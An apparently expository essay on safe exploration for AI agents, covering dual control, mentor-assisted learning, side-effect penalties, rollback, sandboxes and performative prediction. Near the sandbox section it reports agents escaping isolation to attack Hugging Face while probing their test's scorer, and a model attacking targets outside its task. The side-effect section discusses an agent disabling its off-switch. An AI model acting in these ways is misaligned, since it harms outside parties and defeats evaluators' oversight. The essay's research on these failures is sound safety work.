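A member of Cohen's group recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might be missing a great deal. Under the dual-control principle, he was right not to try. The theorem is an argument against requiring an agent to learn everything, and the principle doesn't require that.

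But the decision is only as good as the estimate of r. On the small plant, a few strong readings outweighed a poor prior. An agent can't correct an underestimated risk of ruin that way, because the decisive reading comes too late. It has to learn from other agents' accidents or from smaller ones of its own. Plaut's group gives the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning, and says that its model does not capture this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues compare it to childhood, when parents keep the surroundings nearly ergodic. Parents can accept a broken arm but not a broken neck, and by the time the child leaves home, she should be able to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

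Economists have a related result about irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Development is permanent, while preservation keeps both choices open until better information arrives. Waiting therefore has extra value, which they called quasi-option value. It favours preservation even when the decision maker is indifferent to risk.

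A small example shows the size of the effect. Developing a valley in the first period gives a benefit of 5 in that period. In the second period, the developed valley turns out to be worth either 30 more or 20 less than an undeveloped one, with equal chances, so the average difference is ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = 5.

Developing at once is worth 5 + 5 = 10 on average. A planner who ignores what they could learn by waiting values waiting at 5, the average payoff from developing later, and so develops now. But a planner who waits and learns the answer will develop only in the good case, so waiting is worth ½ × 30 = 15 on average. The quasi-option value is the difference, 15 − 5 = 10, and including it makes waiting better than developing at once.

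In this example the planner learns about the valley by waiting, and once it acts it can no longer use what it learns. In dual control, a controller usually has to act to learn anything. On the runaway plant, waiting neither taught the controller anything nor preserved its options. If waiting revealed nothing about the valley, but a small reversible trial that reduced the payoff by 3 revealed the answer, the planner should run the trial, which would be worth 15 − 3 = 12. The Bellman equation covers both cases, because the value it assigns to each action, including waiting, depends on what the planner will know afterwards and what it will still be able to do.

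Cohen and colleagues list another approach, proposed by Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012, in which the agent takes only actions that will probably let it return to its current state. This rule permits a robot to enter a room with two doors and forbids it to slide down a steep crater. But the agent has to calculate its chance of return from its own model, so an error in the model can still be fatal. The chance has to be very high, because an agent with a 99 per cent chance of return on each of 100 excursions has only a 37 per cent chance of returning from all of them. A strict rule would also forbid useful but irreversible actions, such as delivering a parcel or removing a tumour.

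### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action without taking it, by asking a mentor. If the mentor knows the answer, one question is enough to solve Heaven or Hell. Deciding when to ask is harder, since an agent that always asks is safe but never becomes useful on its own.

Cohen and colleagues propose an idealised agent called Mentee, with separate beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward. To explore, it hands control to the mentor, with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain from watching. As with BayesExp, the information it can gain is finite, so the probability of handing over control tends to zero. By then it accurately predicts the rewards of both its own policy and the mentor's. It would change its policy if the mentor's were better, so in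 the limit it does at least as well as the mentor.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The test favoured Mentee, because traps were the only danger and the mentor knew where all of them were.

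Mentee's guarantee has an acknowledged gap. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but it may still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes that an untried action is good. The guarantee also compares Mentee with how the mentor would perform from Mentee's present position. Once Mentee is in a trap, the mentor would do just as badly from there, so the guarantee still holds.

Kosoy's delegative learning closes this gap for a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis combines a possible environment with a possible policy for the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The agent picks hypotheses by Thompson sampling. It takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action in that state under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Such an action is safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates the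 step to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, with a small risk of discarding the true one.

The advisor need not be skilful, but it must avoid traps and take the best action with at least some small probability. Where every action is safe, an advisor that chooses at random meets these conditions, and the agent can learn to do far better than the advisor. For a planning horizon of H steps, regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, H = 10,000 gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations.

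However, the constant in the regret bound for the least favourable of N hypotheses includes a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even without the constant's other factors, the bound then exceeds the total available reward unless the horizon is longer than about 10¹² steps.

### Transferring advice between similar states

An agent in the physical world rarely meets the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to new states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that it can do so if the states are similar. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state x. If the agent is in state x but follows the advice for state x′, this chance differs by at most L times the distance between x and x′ from what it would be under the right advice for x. They call this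 assumption local generalisation. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances at each step. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's actions.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, it is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the states are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

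The proof divides the interval into many sections. In each, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section doesn't help with the next. Suppose L = 1 and the agent takes a million steps over 10,000 sections and can ask 1,000 questions. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, and the agent has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. The average danger of each wrong action is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

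To get a positive result, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor questions to keep it accurate. It also asks for help whenever its situation is too far from any in which it has received relevant advice. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance rule limits the danger of each. As the run gets longer, the total added chance of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both tend to zero.

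The 2025 paper by Plaut's group extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in worlds with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. It compares the agent's reward on its own path with the mentor's reward on the mentor's path, so the agent's regret includes the reward it loses by entering Hell. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent does not, the regret is T − 1. Regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

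| Dimensions, n | Exponent | Regret, and number of questions, in a million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,600 (3.2%) | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 (18%) | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 (53%) | 10²² |

With one dimension, the agent becomes fairly independent. With ten, over a million steps, the bound allows it to ask on more than half of them and to lose more than half of the possible reward, because the number of questions needed to cover a space rises exponentially with its dimension. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are barely sublinear when the dimension n is large and that data collected beforehand could improve them considerably. Linear plants, with their √T regret, did not have this problem because a reading anywhere gave information about the same few parameters.

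### What the mentor has to supply

All these guarantees depend on the mentor's competence. An agent that matches its mentor also matches the mentor's accident rate. If a mentor makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 steps on average, the chance of surviving a million steps is about 0.005 per cent, and an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues (2024) respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

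A mentor can act safely without understanding every danger. Cohen and colleagues considered letting the mentor veto the agent's actions, which would interfere less with a capable agent. They think this method is better if the mentor can recognise risky actions. But in a complex environment, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and would never occur to them. They might not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

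The agent also has to recognise when it needs help. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm does this by measuring how far the current state is from earlier ones. The measurement has to be perfect, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, a major open problem. Their example of similar states is a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of distance has to place the two spots far apart. For a software agent, two file paths may differ by one letter, with one leading to a scratch folder and the other to the only copy of a firm's records. An agent that had worked in the scratch folder and judged similarity by spelling would not ask for help before changing the records.

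Finally, the mentor has to be available. At one minute per answer, the 31,600 questions in the one-dimensional case would take about 530 hours, and the 534,000 in the ten-dimensional case would take more than four years of 40-hour weeks. In the models, every answer also arrives before the agent has to act. On the runaway plant, a controller at x = 5 that sends a question and waits with zero input enters the trap after eight steps. An answer that takes longer than that comes too late, unless the controller has already identified an input that will hold the plant steady.

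## When a probe affects things the objective does not count

If an agent's reward depends on something unrelated to a firm's records, such as finishing a report, it can overwrite the only copy of those records and carry on as before. The agent has not entered a trap, but the damage is a side effect, a consequence of its action that its objective does not count. Dual control does not account for side effects, because it measures the harm from a probe by the loss the controller is minimising.

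### A test that looks too cheap

An agent must choose one of two settings for an overnight run of 100 jobs and can't change the setting once the run starts. Its objective is to use as few minutes as possible. A job takes 10 minutes under the old setting. Under the new one, either every job takes 6 minutes or every job takes 14, with equal probability, so the settings are equally good on average. If the agent knew which was true, it would save 400 minutes half the time, or 200 on average.

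The agent can test the new setting on the live server, which takes 20 minutes, or on a copy, which takes 60. The live test also delays other people's work by a total of 300 minutes. The table compares each choice with running no test.

| Choice | Minutes saved, as the agent counts them | Delay to other people | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test on the live server | 180 | 300 | −120 |
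| Test on a copy | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The agent picks the live test, which gains it 40 minutes compared with using the copy but takes 300 minutes from other people. A controller that gave future learning no value would have run neither test, so the harm here comes from following the dual-control principle with an incomplete loss function. The error is also systematic, because an agent that tries to learn at the least loss to itself will tend to find tests that burden other people instead.

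The designer could add the delay to the loss, but would have to think of it first. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, point out that each action can have many effects and that listing all the bad ones is impractical. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on disturbance that doesn't require such a list.

### Relative reachability

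Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step, so that the agent receives

reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a ban, a penalty lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough, while still discouraging it from walking through a vase to save a few seconds.

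Their measure d is the average loss of access to other states. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) Then

d(s; s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. While all three are intact, the agent can still bring about any of the eight. After breaking one, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum of 1 in all three cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would incur no further penalty for breaking the others.

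The penalty in this example also has a weakness, because each further broken vase adds only half as much as the one before. In a room with 100 vases, breaking the first ten incurs 99.9 per cent of the largest possible penalty, so breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value access to them, which could correct this.

The choice of baseline causes more trouble. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change, whoever causes it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent could have reached its goal just as quickly without interfering, but it took the sushi off the belt because eating it could not be undone.

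Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so this baseline penalizes the agent for as long as the vase is intact. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break and the penalty would end.

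Krakovna and colleagues later revised their paper to include a better baseline, stepwise inaction, adapted from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). It compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized once for each action, so it gains nothing by reversing a good one. The comparison has to extend some way into the future, because a vase that the agent places on the belt stays intact for the first few steps.

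The table gives the results for the discounted version of relative reachability. In the box test, the agent has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction throughout | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Krakovna and colleagues regard passing these tests as a bare minimum. The successful baseline still depends on inaction being harmless. Their example is a car on a winding road, where doing nothing soon leads to a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

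### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measure impact by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could earn for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

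where λ is the weight of the penalty and both sums run over the auxiliary goals.

An agent might have two auxiliary goals, worth 8 and 2 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again, cuts the first value to 4. The changes total 4, out of a combined value of 10, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is about 0.27. Pushing the crate to one side changes the values to 7.8 and 2.1, for a penalty of about 0.02.

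The formula penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, so that people can still correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to the agent's shutdown, disabling the off-switch greatly increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch.

Planning agents with this penalty and a perfect model achieved the best outcome in each of five small grid worlds. The original version of relative reachability, which penalised only losses and used never acting as its baseline, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their baseline and their treatment of gains, so the tests mainly compare choices of baseline and ways of treating gains.

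Just five random auxiliary goals were enough. Turner and colleagues explain this by a link between goals. For example, breaking an expensive machine interferes with every goal that needs it, probably including the one the designers intended.

Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, which incurs a penalty equal to the weight λ. If the goal has a reward of 1, the net reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes its task when λ is above 1.

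The 2020 paper tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life with billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for building or removing patterns of cells, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that do not count toward its reward. The agent had one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from observations gathered by random exploration. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

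| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did less damage in two of the static tasks. But it usually earned no reward in the task with random new cells. As Turner and colleagues raised λ, their own agent became more conservative until it stopped moving.

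In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) name three limits of the original method: the agent has to work out its best performance on each auxiliary goal, the designer has no principled way to choose λ, and there is no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their version for language-model agents replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers. It raises λ after harmful outcomes and lowers it after harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm to a target the user sets. The method suits harms that people notice quickly and can accept occasionally.

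### The agent must know an effect to price it

Both measures depend on the agent knowing what its actions do. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent initially assumed that it could not get from any state to any other, and corrected this as it moved around. In the room with three vases, an agent that breaks one for the first time has seen only two of the eight states, and it knows a way from the first to the second but not back. As far as it can tell, it has lost access to one state in eight, so the penalty is 0.125 instead of 0.5. If the room also had a door, opening it for the first time would incur the same penalty as breaking a vase, until the agent learned to close it.

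The agent also has to break the vase to learn even this penalty, which is acceptable in a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues' agents explored at a decreasing rate for 9,000 episodes, and the agents in *Conservative Agency* acted at random for 4,000 episodes to learn their auxiliary values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the penalty shapes only the agent's final policy, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. An agent probes because it does not fully know what an action will do, so the penalty is least reliable for the actions that a dual controller would choose for their information.

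An agent could instead assign probabilities to the possible effects and add the average harm to its objective as a penalty. If it thinks an unfamiliar command has a 10 per cent chance of causing 300 minutes of delay for other people, the penalty is 30 minutes. This works for dangers the agent has thought of, but an effect outside its model class adds no penalty, however serious it is.

Recordings of past events can partly resolve this circularity. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites 2021 work by Grinsztajn and colleagues, in which an agent learns from the order of observations which changes are reversible. If intact vases often come before broken ones and never after them, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. The agent can learn this without breaking anything if the recordings include enough broken vases.

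Attainable utility preservation can also penalise a dual controller for learning. The controller's state includes its own beliefs, and it probes so that it can achieve more. If it finds out which of two keys opens a storeroom, the value of an auxiliary goal might rise from 5 to 8. The measured impact would be 3, even though nothing outside the agent has changed. The designer can avoid this by calculating auxiliary values as if the agent already knew its environment, but that requires the knowledge the agent was trying to get. Relative reachability in its usual form does not have this problem because it penalises only losses.

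### Undoing a probe

If an agent can't predict how much harm a probe will do, it may be able to reverse the probe afterwards. A controller that could cancel the loss from a large input and keep the better estimate it gained would have no reason for caution.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built something close to this for language-model agents. When an attempt goes wrong, their system restores an earlier checkpoint of the environment but keeps a summary of what the agent learned. The summary has to leave out facts that the reset has made false. For example, an agent that found a key in a drawer should remember where the key was but not assume that it still has it. On three benchmarks of long tasks, the method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points.

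Few agents have such a reset. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Most of this research concerns how agents accumulate and retrieve information, and Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability.

Many actions have no undo to offer. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's context, which the agent can always restore by deleting the latest entries, from the state of the world. They sort actions into four classes according to their effect on the world:

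- idempotent actions, such as reading a file, which change nothing
- reversible actions, such as creating a file, which have an exact inverse
- compensable actions, such as booking a ticket, which the agent can make up for at some cost
- irreversible actions, such as a payment that has settled.

A designer can sometimes move an action from one class to another by adding an undo function to a tool, but better planning can't change an action's class.

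In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied a similar scale to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

These labels are draft judgments that Waghmare and Sufi made with help from AI, not measurements of damage. Sufi later reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The figure of 115 is therefore uncertain, but if the labels are even roughly right, a large share of the tools that change anything do so permanently.

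### Why a restored file is not enough

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

An agent might change a price in a shared file from 10 to 12 to see whether a report updates. Before it restores the file, a colleague adds a paragraph and a salesperson quotes 12 to a customer. Restoring the old copy resets the price to 10, but it also deletes the paragraph, and the customer still has the quote.

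Waghmare and Sufi tested the part of this problem that happens inside the file, using eight cases in which another writer edited a file after the agent. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the later work every time. A method that compared the saved copy with the later versions removed only the agent's change in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged. Similarly, in a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The database then matched its original state exactly, so comparing the two would not reveal the loss.

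The agent also has to carry out the recovery correctly. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took successful runs, checked that repeating the same actions reliably completed the task, and then led the agent off course partway through. A recovery counted only if the screen matched the earlier state and the rest of the original actions still completed the task. The second condition catches hidden changes that don't show on the screen, such as an altered configuration file.

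When the agents carried on with their task, EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, restored the earlier state less than 1 per cent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had limited success. Telling the agents to return to a particular earlier state raised the recovery rate by about 18 percentage points on average. The improvement was largest for general-purpose models, which suggests that they had some ability to recover but rarely used it. Bang and colleagues think that extensive training on runs that only move forward may have weakened this ability in the specialised models.

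Adding recovery attempts changed the share of completed tasks only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3 to 71.8 per cent, and EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9 to 51.6. Each figure comes from two runs, and the spread between runs was about as large as the changes, so this is weak evidence. In some failures, the agent assumed its recovery had worked and continued as if it were back in the earlier state.

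An agent should therefore value a reversible probe according to how often it succeeds in reversing such probes. If a bad probe causes damage worth 100 and the agent reverses it 20 per cent of the time, the expected damage is 80, but an agent that assumes it will always recover would estimate 0.

### Keeping the probe in a sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can change files and run programs without affecting the rest of the machine. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that saved copies of a sandbox leave out remote services. If an agent updates an online database and writes a local report about it, restoring the sandbox removes the report but not the updates. Some systems hold changes back until the agent or a person commits to them, but these systems can't undo a change they have already released.

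Guo and colleagues' system records a compensating action for each remote change it supports and runs those actions when the agent backtracks. This added only 1 to 3 per cent to completion time in tests on system and database administration. The system can reverse a change only where the remote service offers an operation that does so.

Isolation also limits what the agent can learn, because a test on a copy only shows how the copy behaves. In the example with the two settings, the copy always gave the right answer. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time, because it lacks the live server's traffic, the agent's average saving from the test drops from 200 minutes to 120, or 60 after subtracting the 60 minutes for the test. The live test still looks worth 180 minutes to the agent, so its advantage over the copy grows from 40 minutes to 120. An agent with an incomplete objective therefore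 gains more by leaving the sandbox when the sandbox is less realistic.

Developers rely on isolation when they test what AI agents can do, but in 2026 it sometimes failed. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of test runs. The UK AI Security Institute ran these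 tests in a simulation.

The Hugging Face attack is relevant to probing because, in METR's judgment, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If so, they acted largely to gain information. The attack harmed a company outside their task, just as the live test burdened other people. This does not mean that the agents weighed the information against the harm.

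A dual controller probes the system it has to control, but these agents were investigating the instrument that measured their performance. Such knowledge can raise a score without improving the skill under test. A dual controller knows its loss function from the start, and learning how the loss is calculated has no value in the Bellman equation because the loss is already part of it. A dual controller also chooses from a set of inputs fixed by its designer. The testers meant these agents to be isolated, so an outside company's systems were not in that set.

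A designer could add the reward to the model as another unknown, so that information about it would have value. But the agent would need to know what the people who set the task wanted, and a scorer is only indirect evidence of that. Asking those people would have been a more direct probe and would not have harmed Hugging Face.

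## When people and other agents respond to the probe

Asking people what they want is also a probe, and their answers may depend on why they think they are being asked. A customer who suspects that a shop is testing its prices has a reason to seem reluctant to buy. Testing the small plant did not change its gain, but the response of a person or another agent can depend on what they know about the test, how long it lasts and what they expect the tester to do with the result.

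### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sometimes a prediction is enough to change behaviour. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) represents this effect with D(θ), the distribution of data that people produce once a model with parameters θ is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ.

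A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, so that refitting leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data it brings about. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. In a simplified version, a forecaster announces ½ + θ as the chance of heads, and the true chance is then 0.6 + 0.3θ. The stable forecast is 64.3 per cent, which is also the true chance. But the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 75 per cent, although the true chance is then only 67.5 per cent. The exaggerated forecast has a smaller error because it moves the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. The error falls only from 0.230 to 0.225 here, but a model that predicts people could likewise reduce its error by making them more predictable.

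Refitting alone often finds a stable model. Suppose a central bank publishes an inflation forecast of f per cent, and firms allow for it when they set prices, so that inflation comes out at 1 + εf per cent. The bank first forecasts 0, then publishes each outcome as its next forecast. With ε = 0.5, the outcomes are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, where forecast and outcome agree. With ε = 1.2, they are 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, growing without limit. A forecast of −5 would match its outcome in that case, but refitting moves the forecast away from it.

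Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the population is not too sensitive to the model. For squared error, as in the inflation example, the sensitivity ε must be below 1. They also show that stable and optimal models are close under similar conditions.

A bank that refits like this is a certainty-equivalent controller, and it stops learning once it reaches the stable point. The forecast is then always 2, and so is the outcome, apart from noise. The data fit a constant of 1 with ε = 0.5, but they also fit a constant of 2 with ε = 0, or a constant of 3 with ε = −0.5, which would mean that firms do the opposite of what the forecast suggests. This is the ambiguity that led to bursting. To resolve it, the bank has to deliberately publish a different forecast. A forecast of 3 would give an outcome of 2.5, 2 or 1.5 in the three cases.

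If ε is 0.5, this probe adds a squared error of 0.25. It has no value as long as nothing changes, because the forecast was already right. Suppose the constant later rises from 1 to 2, so that the stable forecast becomes 4. Inflation first comes out at 3. A bank that knows ε can work out the new constant and publish 4 next, while a bank that refits publishes 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, with squared errors that add up to 0.33. One such change is therefore enough for the probe to prevent more error than it added.

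Finding an optimal model takes more probing than finding a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to the data that results from its use. To check that it is optimal, they would also need to know how the population would respond to every other model.

### Slow responses and small trials

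The firms in this example react fully and at once. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) considers populations with memory. In one example, the outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (forecast). With ε = 0.5, each refit raises the forecast by 1 indefinitely, whereas refitting converged for the same ε without memory. This happens because keeping the forecast one point higher raises the outcome by 0.5 in the first round, another 0.25 in the second, and eventually a full point in total. A probe that lasts only one round therefore reveals half of the response.

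The error can be much larger. If only a tenth of the population updates its behaviour in each round, a one-round probe reveals 10 per cent of the eventual effect and a ten-round probe about 65 per cent. Brown and colleagues also analyse groups that learn about a new model at different speeds, and a method that refits each model only after the slowest group has caught up with it. A careful prober would have to wait in the same way. But if the population is also changing for other reasons, its response may be different by the time the probe ends.

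Many companies try a change on a few people first. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests its route predictions on selected users in San Francisco before releasing them to the whole Bay Area. A recommended road stays fast if only a few drivers take it, but jams if everyone does. In the worst case, the people in the trial make the predictions come true and the wider population makes them false.

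Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how wrong a model can be in such cases. The limits depend on the share of people in the trial who changed their behaviour because of the predictions, which the company can often observe. Their example uses German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and a model that sends job seekers at high risk of long-term unemployment to training. As the model sends more people to training, the guarantee about its accuracy in the population weakens, although actual errors could be much smaller than these worst-case bounds. On the small plant, a larger input always gave the controller more information, but here a larger effect on people makes it harder to draw reliable conclusions about them.

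In all these models, behaviour changes with the policy, but the map from policy to behaviour stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues state that using the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution of data. Brown and colleagues relax this by adding a state, but the rule for how the state changes is also fixed. A dual controller can treat ε, or the speed of response, as one more unknown parameter. Economists have a stronger reason to doubt that such parameters stay constant.

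### Brainard's rule and the Lucas critique

Dual control had reached economics by 1973, when Tse presented it at a University of Chicago workshop on stochastic control and economic systems. Economists already had the cautious law from Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) sets out his model, which is the small plant with a policy instrument, such as the interest rate or the budget, as its input.

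Under Brainard's rule, a policymaker who estimates an instrument's effect as m, with variance p, should make a fraction m²/(m² + p) of the move that would be right if m were exact. If the estimated effect is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fraction is 80 per cent. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* calls Brainard's analysis of uncertain parameters the first and most influential.

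In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised an objection that applies to both cautious and probing policies. People act on what they expect the government to do, so the relationships economists measure under one policy may not hold under another. In particular, people who respond one way to surprise moves may respond differently once they know the moves are the rule.

Suppose an extra percentage point of inflation lowers unemployment by 0.25 points, but only if nobody expected it. Workers might mistake higher prices for a rise in the value of their labour. A central bank raises inflation by a point without warning, measures a response of 0.25, and then makes the higher rate permanent. If people's expectations close half the remaining gap to actual inflation each quarter, the response falls to 0.125 in the second quarter and about 0.06 in the third. Eventually the country has higher inflation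 and the same unemployment as before.

An estimator with a forgetting factor would treat the falling response as drift, and the usual remedy for drift is to probe again. Random test noise would be even more misleading. Because nobody can predict it, every perturbation is a surprise, and the measured response stays at 0.25 however long the test lasts. Even if the input is persistently exciting and the estimate is very precise, the test measures the response to surprises, but the bank wanted to know the response to a permanent change. To measure that, the bank has to make the change and keep it in place until people believe it will last.

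### What a monetary experiment would have been worth

A central bank can at least include Lucas's view among its hypotheses and calculate how much an experiment would help to test it. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) did this for the United States of the early 1960s in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*. They fitted two models to data from 1948 to 1963. In the first, which they associate with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, an extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by 0.28 points in the same quarter, whether people expect it or not. In the second, which follows Lucas, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, by 0.25 points for each extra point. The models fit the data almost equally well, but the bank should raise inflation when unemployment is high if the first is right, and always aim for zero inflation if the second is.

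The bank's state consists of the unemployment rate and α, the probability it assigns to the trade-off model. Cogley and colleagues solved the Bellman equation for a bank that accounts for how its policy will change α. They compared this bank with one that updates α by Bayes's rule but chooses each policy as if α would never change again, which makes it a cautious controller.

The two behaved almost identically, and their expected losses differed by well under 1 per cent. The table shows how many quarters α took, in the median run, to come within 0.01 of the truth. Unemployment starts at its natural rate in all these runs.

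| True model | Starting probability of the trade-off model | Quarters, with experiments | Quarters, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | 0.01 | 247 | 267 |
| Trade-off | 0.28 | 52 | 65 |
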